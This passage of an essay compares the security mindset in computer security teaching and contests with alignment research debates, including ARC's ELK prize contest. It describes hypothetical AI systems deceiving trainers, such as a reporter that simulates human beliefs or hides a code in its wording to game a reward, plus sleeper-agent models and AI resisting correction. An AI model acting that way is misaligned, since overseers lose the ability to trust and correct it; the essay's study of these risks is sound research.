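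Training supplies this kind of pressure only if the failure earns a better score. In ARC's vault example, correct labels don't favour the human simulator, so the risk depends on how often training happens to find it. If the labels contain predictable mistakes, the human simulator scores better and training selects for dishonesty.

Pope's own figure shows how much this matters. Suppose that 1 per cent of the networks a method can produce are dangerous, and a developer trains 100 of them and keeps the one that most impresses his evaluators. The chance that at least one of the 100 is dangerous is 63 per cent (1 − 0.99^100). The chance that he keeps a dangerous one is only 1 per cent if dangerous networks impress the evaluators no more than the others, but it rises to 63 per cent if they always impress more, perhaps because they tell people what they want to hear.

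Pope expects that developers could turn a method that is 99 per cent reliable into a nearly perfect one by training several networks and having them check one another. That would help if the networks failed independently, but networks trained on the same mistaken labels could easily fail in the same way, as Coral's seven keys shared one bug.

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* distinguishes defending against a misaligned AI from using gradient descent to find a safe model. Its author admits to having confused the two until the day before. A misaligned AI will look for any gap in its overseers' defences, so closing only some of the gaps achieves very little. Gradient descent doesn't seek out bad models, so the risk depends on how common they are among the models it might find. If half of those models were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be 50 per cent.

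In an online exchange, Pope told a critic that the laws governing training aren't adversaries, and that large models already learn from their general training to interpret limited instructions roughly as people intend. The critic agreed that training is neutral, but thought that most combinations of training data and objective would lead to an AI with the wrong aims, so choosing a good one requires security mindset. They were now disagreeing about how many of the available training set-ups are dangerous, which people can't determine from experience with computer security.

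### The diamond and the contorted plan

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, is more worried about what builders do after a breaker finds a counterexample. Commenting as TurnTrout on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, he complains that builders keep treating speculative dangers as settled and planning around them. After a few rounds, he says, they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space" and may have lost touch with the actual problem.

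Turner's example is a network that has learned by predicting data and imitating people. He conjectures that it will know about training in general but won't have a detailed model of its own training. Developers then reward it only for approaching a diamond. A breaker would point out that this reward fits two motives, wanting diamonds and wanting whatever the training process rewards. Turner thinks the outcome depends on which concept the first few updates attach to. If they attach to the diamond, the network soon earns its rewards by seeking diamonds, and little error remains to strengthen the other motive.

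He says that this argument may well fail. It bothers him that builders hear the objection, conclude that simple reinforcement learning (training by reward) can't work, and design something very complicated to replace it. They could instead ask under what conditions the network would come to model the feedback process. Researchers could investigate this now by taking an agent trained on imitation, finding the concepts that influence its decisions, and checking which ones get stronger when they add rewards.

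Demski replies that the builder is already allowed to do this. If a builder claims that at least one coin will land heads and the breaker says they could all land tails, the two of them should work out the probability. For ten coins it is about one in a thousand, which may be too high if the result is a catastrophe, but for billions of coins it is too small to worry about. If the breaker exposes an assumption that an experiment could test, the builder's next move is to run the experiment.

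Turner agrees that this would be productive, and says he was criticising the game as he remembered people playing it, not the ideal version. Demski allows that players may be giving counterexamples too much weight. He thinks of the game as a search through many possible plans, where a player who gets stuck should return to plans that looked unpromising earlier. On that view, Turner's objection is a reason to play the game better, but it still matters because critics learn from the version that people actually play.

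They still disagreed about how much experiments can settle. Demski compares tests on current networks to checking one side of a hill to learn what is on the other. He also suspects that a large enough network contains, from the start, a small part that happens to model the training process. Training would then have to favour the diamond over that part, even though the rewards are consistent with both.

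Turner answers that this argument would condemn any training objective, even a perfect one. He also expects early updates to build simple features, such as edge detectors, long before the network can model its own training. Demski would consider the problem of networks deceiving their trainers basically solved if someone could show that training favours simplicity in a sense that rules out such networks. According to him, people had tried to show this and failed. He guesses that safe training will need objectives that examine a network's internals as well as its outputs.

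### Proof of concept

Some people in computer security hold critics to a stricter standard, "POC || GTFO" (roughly, "proof of concept or get out"). A critic gets no credit for a flaw until somebody has shown that it can be exploited, ideally in a deployed product and at least in a toy program. The LessWrong user lc recommended this standard to alignment researchers in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* (2023).

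According to lc, people remember the warnings that came true and forget the rest, so a critic gains by listing everything that could go wrong. He adds that critics can too easily invent an attack that convinces an ordinary engineer but fails in practice because the system's defenders have already thought of it. He compares such critics to chess players who "see ghosts", meaning they imagine attacks that aren't on the board and lose track of their real weaknesses.

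He illustrates the standard with an imaginary conversation from the 1980s about fingerd, a network program written in C. Careless C code can write past the end of the memory it has reserved. A security researcher warns the developer that a long message could overwrite the program's instructions, a kind of attack the researcher once heard somebody describe at a party. The developer makes the memory that holds the instructions read-only, but the Internet still goes down because the real attack works differently.

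In the second version, the developer demands a demonstration. The researcher spends eight weeks producing one and discovers that his original idea was wrong. The attack works because an overlong password can change the address the program returns to when it finishes a step, so that it runs code the attacker supplied. The developer blocks this attack by stopping the computer from running code in the area of memory where the attacker's code is stored. But another attacker finds a way around the new defence, and the Internet goes down anyway.

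The demonstration corrected a misunderstanding of the attack and led to a better patch. But lc himself says that neither speaker has security mindset, because they never think of changing the language or its compiler to make memory errors impossible. His example therefore supports using demonstrations as a check on ordinary paranoia, but they don't replace deep security.

The standard is fair for a critic who claims that a particular flaw exists. But a builder who claims that a system almost certainly has no serious flaw is making the stronger claim and needs to justify it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, treats certain crashes as security problems because it presumes that somebody could exploit some of them with enough effort. Defenders of the standard reply that attackers have exploited thousands of similar bugs, whereas alignment researchers have no comparable record and can't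 agree on what the real problems are.

A very small demonstration can be enough to justify preparing for a larger danger if a good theory connects the two. In 2006 cryptographers held a conference on codes that quantum computers couldn't break, although the best demonstration had only factored 15 into 3 and 5. They understood the algorithm well enough to know what a larger machine would do with it. Nobody has a comparably good theory of how a failure in a small neural network carries over to a much more capable one.

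Pope gives an example of how hard such demonstrations are to interpret. Some researchers worry about "optimization demons", self-reinforcing patterns that exploit flaws in a search process and redirect it. A LessWrong user built a small example in which gradient descent produced one. About two and a half years later, someone increased its dimensions from 16 to 1,000 and got very different results, which weakly suggested that demons become less common as systems grow. Realistic networks have vastly more dimensions still, and readers drew different conclusions. An attack on a password file is easier to interpret because it either gives the attacker access or fails.

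*I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* complained in 2023 that researchers had demonstrated almost none of the failures they warned about, and those few only in toy systems. That judgement was about the models of 2023 and needs rechecking before anyone applies it to those of 2026. One commenter under lc's post also thought that the models of the time were incapable of most of the big failures, in which case the lack of demonstrations was very weak evidence about later models.

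In the same discussion, lc ranks demonstrations by how natural they are. Failures in real products come first, then failures produced with standard tools, then failures that researchers produce by setting up unusual conditions. Somebody asked where Anthropic's "sleeper agents" belonged, language models that researchers had intentionally trained to misbehave when given a certain cue. Such a model is useful for testing whether a safeguard would work, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce one.

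The demand for evidence came up again over the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI. They argue that AIs trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from ours and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them, once the AIs are more powerful than humans. They say developers won't be able to foresee which preferences training will give an AI, just as it would have been hard to foresee that evolution would give humans a taste for ice cream. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that these arguments aren't based on evidence.

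No one can demonstrate the whole story in advance, because it concerns AIs that have already become more powerful than people. But researchers can test part of it by predicting what preferences a training method will produce in existing models and checking how often they are right. Pope attacked the comparison with evolution in 2023, arguing that evolution shaped how humans learn and only indirectly what they come to value, while gradient descent adjusts the trained network itself.

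### Planning for the worst case

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano looks for a training method for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in "egregious misalignment", his term for an AI strategically deceiving people and resisting correction. This standard is stricter than asking for a plan that will probably work, but it doesn't require a working demonstration. The method also has to be competitive, so that developers who use it don't fall behind others.

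He sets such a high standard for practical reasons. Inventing one failure story is often quicker than finding out how an algorithm behaves in practice. Researchers can also test a method on simple, extreme examples, and a method that survives them has a good chance of working on future AI, whatever it looks like. According to a comment under *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, the worst case is also often much easier to reason about than a realistic one.

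As in ARC's game, a builder can rule out a failure story by finding a contradiction in it. Christiano once criticised a plan for making an AI's model of the world understandable to humans by imagining an AI that predicts events by simulating atoms. He then noticed that this was impossible, because the AI would have to simulate the computer it was running on. But a less detailed model would cause the same problem if its concepts were alien to people.

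In 2021 he gave himself a 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding a strategy that looked as though it worked. He thought that failure would probably still reveal simple cases in which misalignment seems inevitable. (His 10 per cent estimate of 2026 covers ARC's most ambitious goals and includes a deadline, so it doesn't show by itself that he has become more pessimistic.)

This method rejects plans that would probably work. Suppose researchers have ten plans, each with one known way to fail that has a 2 per cent chance of happening. A worst-case researcher rejects all ten. That makes sense if she is looking for a general solution, but it would be a bad reason to withhold the plans from a developer whose current plan has a 30 per cent chance of failing. This drawback is also easy to overlook, because nobody sees whether a rejected plan would have succeeded.

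Christiano doesn't offer his method as a rule for the whole field. He thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work would matter. Even a method that looked good on paper would leave much to measure, such as whether the safe version costs 1.01 or 101 times as much as the ordinary one.

People may plan for the worst for different reasons, and *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* explains that each reason calls for a different answer to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They know this is usually false, but a code that works under that assumption will also work under easier ones. Other people worry about the sum of many small risks. A terrorist is unlikely to join the team that labels an AI's training data and poison the data, but there may be 100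 scenarios about as plausible. If they were independent and each had a 0.1 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 9.5 per cent.

Another reason is that extra work may do the most good when success and disaster are about equally likely. If the chance of success follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and steepest in the middle, the benefit of a little more progress is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of disaster. This is 0.25 when p is 50 per cent and about 0.01 when p is 1 or 99 per cent, so the same work achieves about 25 times as much in the balanced case. Somebody who thinks disaster unlikely should therefore concentrate on situations worse than he expects, and somebody as pessimistic as Yudkowsky on situations better than he expects.

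### Who is being concrete?

Christiano and Soares both look for ways plans could fail, but they disagree about how precise a critic has to be. Soares argued that most alignment research misses the hard part of the problem, which he connects with a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but the good behaviour it learned in training doesn't. He expects many of those abilities to come from outside training, much as humans get many of theirs from culture and textbooks.

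Christiano answered that researchers should try to make progress on the hardest difficulties they can describe concretely, and shouldn't become too pessimistic about an approach until they can see fairly clearly where it gets stuck. Another participant objected that describing the problem concretely may be the hard part, in which case this method is bound to fail.

Christiano replied that "concrete" doesn't have to mean formal. He wants examples of the difficulty, an explanation of why it makes particular approaches fail, and a willingness to change one's mind if it doesn't appear where expected. He said he would have agreed with Soares if they had examined many plausible approaches, found that they failed, and then introduced the sharp left turn to describe what the failures had in common.

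Someone suggested that the two sides had the same complaint about each other, since Christiano found Soares and Yudkowsky vague about problems and they found him vague about solutions. Christiano disagreed, saying that ARC was writing down actual algorithms and looking for cases in which those algorithms did the wrong thing. He thought the real dispute was about what kind of concreteness is possible or desirable.

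Christiano has the better case when it comes to criticising a plan, because a builder can't do much after hearing that the plan misses the hard part. But a vague doubt can still be correct. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski considers a breaker who feels that a whole plan is doomed but can find only small technical faults. Those faults are worth knowing about even if the feeling is wrong, and if it is right, the breaker can at least rule out the builder's proposals one at a time, which Demski counts as slow progress.

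### When each approach fits

Deep security is worth the effort when something selects for a failure and people couldn't recover from it. An AI looking for a way past its overseers selects for failures, and so does a training process that rewards false answers its evaluators believe. A critic of such a system should ask whether any bad state exists. Pope's advice to ask how often a method fails is better when nothing selects for failures and developers can repair the damage, provided they test enough cases to measure the failure rate.

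Turner's advice suits decisions about what to research. A plan with a plausible counterexample may still deserve an experiment, particularly if the experiment is cheap and the systems it uses resemble the ones that matter. But "we haven't yet shown that it fails" is too weak a reason to approve a system for use when the failure could be irreversible. Demanding a demonstration works best when current systems already have the abilities the failure requires. When no system has those abilities yet, a critic can reasonably offer an argument instead, if she states which step would be wrong if the failure never appeared.

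Worst-case reasoning suits a search for a method that will work under many conditions, but it is a poor way to choose between imperfect plans. Demski compares deploying powerful AI to asking an untrained person to design a bridge by tomorrow. The best option is probably to deliver no design. But if somebody is going to build the bridge anyway, the critic has to say which design is least likely to fall down.

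## Has computer security managed to teach this way of thinking?

Computer security teachers can show that students learn techniques and get better at predicting an opponent's moves. They have much less evidence that anyone has learned deep security from a course. Schneier has often wondered how much of the security mindset is innate. His impression, for which he gave no data, is that it is far harder to teach than cryptography, safecracking or document forgery.

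Good exam results don't prove that a course has taught the security mindset. A student might leave with more technical skill and more ordinary paranoia but no grasp of deep security. Graduates who do well may also have had these abilities before they enrolled.

### Reviewing pill boxes and traffic lights

Schneier wrote his essay partly to praise a course that Tadayoshi Kohno was teaching at the University of Washington. Kohno encouraged his undergraduates to post security reviews of everyday things on a blog, and they reviewed smart pill boxes, traffic lights, safe deposit boxes and their own dormitories. One student wrote that, after a service, she had only needed to give her last name to collect her car from the dealership. She considered how a thief could exploit this and whether it made sense for the dealership to be so relaxed. Schneier had quibbles about the dealer's liability and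 insurance, but he regarded those as matters of domain expertise and cared more that she had noticed the weakness.

In the University of Washington's *How to think like a security professional*, Kohno explains the purpose of the blog. He asks readers to imagine an advertisement for a new product, the Miracle Foo. Most people wonder how soon they can use it, while someone with the security mindset wonders whether it could be subverted "by doing Blah", and may already have a specific method in mind. Kohno wants this habit to outlast the technical material, some of which he expects to be out of date within ten years.

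In *Computer Security and Privacy*, the opening lecture of the 2009 course, Kohno (2009) compares the blog to learning a foreign language by moving to the country. He says students should think about security outside class too, for instance when they walk past a bank. Each review follows a template in which the student summarises the system, lists what is worth protecting and who might attack it, suggests weaknesses and defences, and then weighs the risks. Students may guess at weaknesses if they admit they are guessing. Kohno likes to draw a table with adversaries on one axis and assets on the other. His list of adversaries has ten entries, from national governments to ex-friends, so a system with six assets would give a student 60 combinations to think about.

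The template is good practice in ordinary paranoia, especially for people who don't find it natural, because the table suggests enemies they would have missed. It doesn't ask what the designer had to believe. Kohno's main example does get that far. He takes the class through an electronic voting machine, and several of its flaws are separate mistakes that an engineer could repair one by one:

- The machine doesn't authenticate its ballot files, so a poll worker could alter one and have votes for Mickey Mouse go to Donald Duck.
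- Nor does it authenticate the tokens that voters use, so a voter could make extra tokens and vote again.
- It stores votes in the order people cast them, under an encryption key that had been sitting in the software since at least 1998. A poll worker could therefore find out how people voted.

But Kohno also points out that anyone who controls the machine's software or hardware can do whatever they want. The three repairs don't help with this, because each works only if the machine is running the intended program.

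His syllabus describes getting the security mindset as the hardest part of the course, but the blog counted for only 15 per cent of an undergraduate's grade. Labs covering standard attacks on software, websites and networks counted for 45 per cent, and a final exam and textbook-style questions made up the rest. A good grade was therefore mostly evidence of technical skill.

The reviews are direct evidence of ordinary paranoia, but we can't tell from them how much of it the students had before the course. Kohno tells readers that if they fill in the blank about the Miracle Foo straight away, they probably already have the mindset. An advanced security course is likely to attract such people. He could have measured what the course added by collecting reviews in the first and last weeks and having someone mark them without knowing which week each came from.

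### Thinking as the opponent

Seth Hamman, who directs the cybersecurity programme at Cedarville University in Ohio, complained in a talk for teachers that "thinking like a hacker" is too vague a goal to plan lessons around or assess (Hamman, 2020). He used the psychologist Robert Sternberg's division of intelligence into analytical, creative and practical parts. SoS-VO's *Adversarial Thinking*, a set of slides that draws on Hamman's lessons, lists three corresponding attributes of hackers: technological capabilities, unconventional perspectives and a way of reasoning. Hamman concentrates on the last, which he calls strategic reasoning, and teaches it through game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each side's best choice depends on what the other side does.

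In an invented example, a company has two servers and can guard only one each night. Breaking into the first is worth 10 to an attacker if it is unguarded, and breaking into the second is worth 4. If the company guards the first every night, the attacker takes 4 every night from the second. If it instead guards the first with probability q and the second otherwise, the attacker can expect 10(1 − q) from the first and 4q from the second. These are equal when q is 10/14, or about 71 per cent, and he then expects about 2.9 whichever he chooses. The company has cut its expected losses by more than a quarter without buying another guard, by working out how its policy would look to the attacker. In his material for teachers, Hamman calls this change of viewpoint the major lesson of game theory.

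In *Teaching Game Theory to Improve Adversarial Thinking in Cybersecurity Students*, Hamman, Hopkinson and colleagues tested students before and after two hours of basic game theory. The students became significantly better at anticipating other people's strategic actions. A difference in talent between two groups can't explain the improvement, because the same students took both tests. Familiarity with the test might explain it, unless other students also took the test twice but without the lesson. Hamman and colleagues suggest that the lesson may also change how students see their subject, by making them think about human opponents as well as technical best practice. A better score after two hours of teaching is weak evidence for that change of habit.

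The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, which takes the same approach, claims that people can acquire strategic thinking "relatively easily". Schneier is talking about a different ability, so the two don't contradict each other. His ant example depends on taking an unconventional perspective, which the textbook only touches on. A game theory exercise begins with a list of the moves open to each player, and solving it won't add a move like "write somebody else's address on the card".

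So the test measured one part of ordinary paranoia, the ability to predict what an opponent will do when his options are known. In the two-server example, an attacker might bribe the guard, or the company might have forgotten a third server. Someone with deep security would ask why anybody believed the list of moves was complete.

Others have since taken up the approach. Boise State University's *Hacking the mind of a hacker* (2021) announced a three-year project to combine game theory with practical exercises on virtual machines, in which students would play several roles. Its principal investigator, Dagher, called game theory "the core for adversarial thinking". The announcement describes a plan, so it isn't evidence that the method works.

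### A contest with three phases

Researchers led by a group at the University of Maryland collected far more data by running contests in which teams wrote software and then attacked one another's. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) reported on 116 teams that took part in 2015. A longer paper with the same title (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2019) added a 2016 contest, bringing the total to 156 teams.

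Each phase lasted about two weeks. Teams first wrote a program to the organisers' specification, which included security goals. They then received the source code of every working program and looked for faults. Finally, the builders could repair the faults the breakers had found.

The organisers set three tasks. In the first, teams wrote a log of visitors to an art gallery. Nobody without the right token should be able to read or alter the log, even with direct access to the file. The second was a cash machine and a bank that exchanged messages over a network where an attacker could read, change or insert them. The third was a database whose users decided who else could read or write their data.

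Builders lost points for every fault that breakers found, and the breakers gained points. An ordinary error was worth 25 points, a crash caused by misusing memory 50, and a proven breach of security 100. Teams that found the same fault shared the points, so four teams that found the same breach would get 25 each, as much as one team would get for an ordinary error that no one else found. This rule encouraged breakers to look for faults that were hard to find.

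Breakers had to submit test cases that exposed the faults, and a program judged most of them. Critics therefore got no credit without a demonstration, which is the standard lc recommended to alignment researchers.

| | Gallery log | Cash machine | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that took part in breaking | 65 | 43 | 33 |
| Those that had also qualified as builders | 58 | 35 | 22 |
| Bug reports | 24,796 | 3,701 | 3,749 |
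| Share of reports accepted | 38% | 67% | 55% |
| Share of accepted reports that builders' repairs covered | 24% | 39% | 45% |

The judging program rejected 62 per cent of the reports on the gallery log. Some of those may have described real flaws that the program could not check, but many were presumably false alarms. Breakers could send in thousands of doubtful reports because checking them took the organisers almost no effort. Critics of alignment proposals rarely have that advantage.

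### Are builders better breakers?

Ruef and colleagues concluded that teams which had successfully built a program were significantly better at finding security bugs in other people's. The result remained statistically significant, but only barely, when the third contest was added. In that later analysis, these teams found about four more security bugs than other breaking teams, after adjusting for team size and contest (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 7.92).

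The p-value was 0.045, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Parker and colleagues had tried every combination of their chosen factors and kept the one that best balanced fit against complexity. P-values calculated after such a search tend to be too low. When they counted points for all kinds of fault, not just security bugs, the builders' lead was no longer significant.

Selection could easily explain the lead. Of the 141 teams that took part in breaking, 115 had qualified as builders. The comparison group was the other 26, of which 18 had tried and failed to build a working program in two weeks and 8 hadn't tried. Parker and colleagues find it intuitive that building a system teaches people how similar systems fail, but acknowledge that the weaker breakers may simply have been weaker programmers. To find out, organisers could take teams of similar ability, have half build the system first,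 and give the other half an unrelated programming task of the same length.

Even if building does help, the benefit may be narrow. The builders were attacking programs written to a specification they had just spent two weeks working on. Somebody who has built a cash machine knows where people go wrong in building one, which is closer to what Schneier calls domain expertise than to a general habit of mind. Having the cash machine teams attack the database would have been a better test of the mindset.

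The contests also provide a rough test of whether security courses work. Most teams came from an online programme whose participants averaged about ten years' programming experience and had just finished four security courses. The other 22 teams were university students with less experience and training. If the courses had produced a security mindset, the online teams should have been better at breaking. Parker and colleagues tried this difference as a factor, but it does not appear in either of their final models of breaking success or in their model of which programs contained security bugs.

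With only 22 teams on one side, a real effect could have gone unnoticed. But the online teams' one advantage supports Schneier. In the first two contests, their programs scored 119 points more for correctness and speed before anybody attacked them. The difference disappeared once the database contest was included. Parker and colleagues suspect that the cryptography these teams had studied was useful for the log and the cash machine but irrelevant to the database. If they are right, the courses had taught expertise that helped only with problems that required it.

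### Measuring the breakers

Thirty-four of the breaking teams used specialised techniques such as fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails). This gave them no significant advantage in the number of bugs they found. Such tools are good at provoking crashes, but most of the security flaws came from design mistakes or misused cryptography, which people had to notice for themselves.

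The attacks all showed ordinary paranoia, and some were very clever. One cash machine encrypted its messages but still responded differently to successful and failed withdrawals. The attackers requested a series of withdrawals and noted which ones failed to narrow down a customer's balance. For the database, however, Parker and colleagues saw only tests of unusual cases and no sophisticated attacks.

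The scoring gave breakers little reason to look for deeper flaws. Someone who noticed that a program's keys weren't random enough had found a false assumption, but earned nothing without exploiting it. Parker and colleagues expected breakers to skip such flaws because exploiting them takes more effort. In the first two contests, a team could also claim at most two security breaches per program, so proving that the whole design was unsound would score no more than finding two small holes.

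### Designs with fewer assumptions

The programs contain better evidence about deep security. A common mistake in the gallery log was to authenticate each record separately, which makes it quicker to add a new one. An attacker couldn't forge a record but could swap two, changing the recorded order of events. The builders had assumed that if every record was genuine, the whole history was too. One successful team authenticated the whole file, so it didn't need that assumption.

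Many of the cash machines had a similar weakness. They encrypted their messages without including a number that changed each time, so an attacker could record a deposit message and send it again, and the bank would credit the account twice. A message from a real cash machine didn't prove that somebody had just paid in money.

In the database task, the most successful teams put all their permission checks in one function. Teams that wrote a separate check for every command had to trust that they hadn't forgotten any. Many also failed to trace a permission back to its source. If Bob shared his right to read a file with Charlie and then lost that right, Charlie could still read the file.

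The choice of programming language mattered as well. Of the 21 programs written in C or C++, 17 had a security bug. Parker and colleagues estimate that the odds of having one were about 11 times lower for programs in other statically typed languages, such as Java. Dividing the C and C++ odds of 17 to 4 by 11 gives a probability of about 28 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for C and C++. The estimate of 11 is very uncertain, with a plausible range from about 2 to 50.

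Much of the difference came from careless use of memory, which languages like Java are designed to prevent. All five insecure C and C++ programs in the gallery contest had a crash of this kind, and for three of them it was the only security problem. Neither speaker in lc's story about fingerd thinks of solving the problem by choosing a safer language. Safer languages did have a drawback, since C and C++ programs scored about 112 points more for correctness and speed.

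These results suggest that removing an assumption works better than defending it, but they are much weaker evidence about whether people can learn to remove assumptions. A team may have used Java because its members knew Java, or chosen a good cryptographic library because a lecturer recommended one, and been protected without thinking about assumptions. If so, giving programmers safer tools may achieve more than trying to change how they think, at least in fields where such tools already exist.

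The repair phase could have been a more direct test, because a builder who has received a bug report can either patch that one fault or remove its cause. In the gallery contest, 375 repairs dealt with 2,252 reports, or about six each, so many reports did share a cause. But a large share of teams repaired nothing, and offering prizes to lower-ranked teams in the third contest didn't change that. The rules also favoured narrow repairs. Judges rejected any repair that corrected more than one conceptual flaw, so a redesign that eliminated three at once might have earned its builder nothing. Fearing rejection, some builders submitted several specific repairs where a general one would have been acceptable.

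### People who already have it

In *The security mindset*, Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified with a short description of the mindset. They distinguished three connected activities: monitoring for possible anomalies, investigating an anomaly to see whether it reveals a flaw, and evaluating how much the flaw matters in a wider context. They report that these activities develop in different ways.

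If that is right, a teacher may succeed with one of the three and fail with another. Kohno's blog mainly exercises monitoring, while his template adds some practice in evaluating. Deep security doesn't exactly match any of the three. Investigating comes closest, but only if the investigator asks which belief the anomaly has proved wrong, as Yudkowsky's Coral does about crashes.

Interviews of this kind are more useful for forming ideas than for testing them. Everybody in the sample believed they had the mindset, and nobody checked whether they found more flaws than colleagues who didn't claim to have it. Their accounts of how they acquired it are also hard to interpret, because someone may remember taking locks apart as a child but forget friends who did the same and went into unrelated work.

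The interviewees mostly spoke well of the security mindset, but some described strain on their mental health, tension at work and damage to personal relationships. A reader of Kohno's blog had predicted similar harm, arguing that trust is the most efficient way for people to deal with one another and that replacing it with a security mindset would make life "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish and short". Kohno had promised students that they would never again see an advertisement without wondering what an adversary might do with the product. Students might be happier if they could save the habit for work, but his comparison with learning a language suggests that they learn it by using it all the time.

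*Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* describes a study in which cybersecurity personnel were more suspicious than other military personnel, and those with more years in cyber roles were more suspicious still. The work may make people more suspicious, or selection may again explain the pattern, if trusting people leave cyber roles sooner.

The same article cites a study of 139 people working in cybersecurity, which compared their test results with ratings from their superiors. Ability to detect errors correlated at 0.23 with the ratings, so it accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in them. Technical knowledge did not correlate significantly with the ratings. It could still matter, because employers had presumably turned away applicants who lacked it, leaving too little variation among the people they hired for a correlation to appear.

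Experience doesn't seem to help much with noticing false beliefs, the ability closest to deep security. Parker and colleagues describe an experiment by Daniela Oliveira and her colleagues on "blindspots", which are a developer's misunderstandings or oversights about a software component he is using. The blindspots made developers worse at recognising security problems, and experienced developers were no better than others at spotting them. A developer could therefore spend years becoming more suspicious of other people and still not notice his assumptions about his own code.

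## What have open contests in proposing and breaking produced?

In January and February 2022, ARC invited the public to play builder in the ELK game while its own researchers played breaker. A program judged most of the attacks in the Maryland contests, but ARC had only its researchers' judgement. An entry therefore did well if the researchers couldn't defeat it with a counterexample they had already published.

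### Rules of the ELK contest

In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC asked for a training strategy that survived every counterexample published so far. An entrant could win $5,000 without solving the whole problem, as long as anyone trying to break the strategy "would need to specify something new". ARC reserved $50,000 for an idea it hadn't considered that also either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break.

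ARC listed the features that make a case difficult. For example, the predictor's model of the world might be vastly larger than the human's, or tampering might be impossible to discover because the camera and controls were connected to a convincing simulation instead of the room. Entrants had to handle a world with all these features at once, or argue that some were impossible or contradicted each other. ARC also explained a general strategy for breakers, which is to imagine a model that chooses its answers purely to score well in training and ask what it would do.

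The list of counterexamples could grow during the contest. If several people submitted similar ideas, ARC might publish the idea with a counterexample. Later entries also had to address that counterexample, so a proposal that would have qualified in January could fail if submitted in February.

Entrants to ARC's ELK contest needed no qualifications. They could send a rough outline first and get a one-line verdict on whether it was likely to qualify. One entrant posted some "hand-wavy" ideas in a comment under *Prizes for ELK proposals*. ARC thought its existing counterexamples covered these ideas, and the entrant hoped ARC would explain why.

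### What the entrants sent

ARC received 197 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. About one in six proposals won a prize, and none won the $50,000 prize.

ARC grouped the proposals by the counterexample that defeated them. These are the main groups:

| Idea | ARC's counterexample | Best award |
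|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The reporter uses that state as a random seed to pick a story that fits the video | Honourable mention |
| Penalise reporters that would help another model predict humans | The reporter is a human simulator, scrambled so that other models can't easily use it | Honourable mention |
| Reward answers that help a second AI with some task | The reporter hides a code in its answers | Prize |
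| Penalise big changes in the answers when the predictor's state barely changes | The predictor stores facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change | Prize |
| Let the reporter use only a few parts of the predictor's state | It may take fewer parts to work out what a human believes than what is true | Prize |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The best compression keeps only what a human would conclude | Prize |
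| Change one answer, rerun the predictor and check that the other answers make sense | The reporter detects the change and simulates a human answering a "what if" question | Prize |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | The predictor adopts a new way of representing the world, and simulating a human is easier than translating it | Prize |

Sixteen of the 29 entries in ARC's list of prizewinners by approach use the idea of helping a second AI. Of the two reporters, only the direct translator gives answers containing information about the predictor's state that isn't in the video. Its honest answers should therefore help a second AI guess that state better than the human simulator's answers would.

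The reporter can also help by cheating, using its choice of wording as a code. If it has two ways to phrase every answer, 100 answers can carry 100 bits of information, whether or not the answers are true. Entrants responded by restricting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent with one another. ARC then imagined a reporter that encodes information in its choice among all the consistent stories that fit the video, including stories that differ on whether anybody tampered with the camera.

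Each of these fixes makes it harder to send a code, but the reward still depends on how much the second AI learns, whether or not the answers are true. To defeat them, ARC had to assume that the reporter could find and use a much more complicated code. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption and awarded prizes to entries that forced it to make one. Entries that a simple code could defeat got at most an honourable mention.

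Other winners looked for a different property of honest answers. One imagined a robber who puts a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt and halving the time on each later attempt. By the tenth, it takes about two thousandths of a second, and the screen goes up between two frames of the video. Events in the room have hardly changed since the ninth attempt, so the direct translator's answer stays the same, but the human simulator's answer suddenly switches from "The diamond is gone" to "The diamond is there". A penalty on sudden switches would therefore favour honesty, provided that the predictor represents similar events in similar ways. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that does not.

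ARC was least sure of its reply to the compression idea. The simplest way for a bad reporter to compress the predictor's state requires listing every possible world, and ARC didn't know whether a practical shortcut would always exist. It said the idea does seem to make cheating harder.

Some people proposed adding sensors or making them harder to tamper with, as the ordinary paranoid did for the vault. Others proposed training several reporters and keeping those that agree. This has the same weakness as Quintin Pope's idea of having networks check one another, because human simulators would also agree with each other.

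Most entrants proposed variations on approaches ARC already knew. ARC said that some perspectives, tricks and counterexamples were new to it, but that it had underestimated how similar the proposals would be. It also admitted that it made many fuzzy judgements and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

One entrant argued in the comments that nobody had broken his fifth proposal. After a long exchange, the ARC researcher answering him realised that he had been looking at the entrant's second proposal. The researcher agreed that one version of the fifth was more promising than some of the others, and sketched a counterexample that he said wasn't yet a formal description. Breakers can misunderstand a plan, and this entrant found that out only because he argued.

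### Finding recruits

Holden Karnofsky, who couldn't win a prize because he was on ARC's board, urged people to enter its contest. He said the contest was mostly meant to find potential employees for ARC, which then consisted of Paul Christiano and Mark Xu. ARC worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they thought they needed more experience.

Karnofsky liked the contest because it asked for one move in a game, with several examples to learn from, instead of a solution to an overwhelming problem. He warned that most people would spend over half their time trying to understand the rules. He estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on it and that his proposals would have earned $15,000 had he been eligible. None of them excited him as progress on alignment, but he felt he understood ARC's report well enough to nitpick it.

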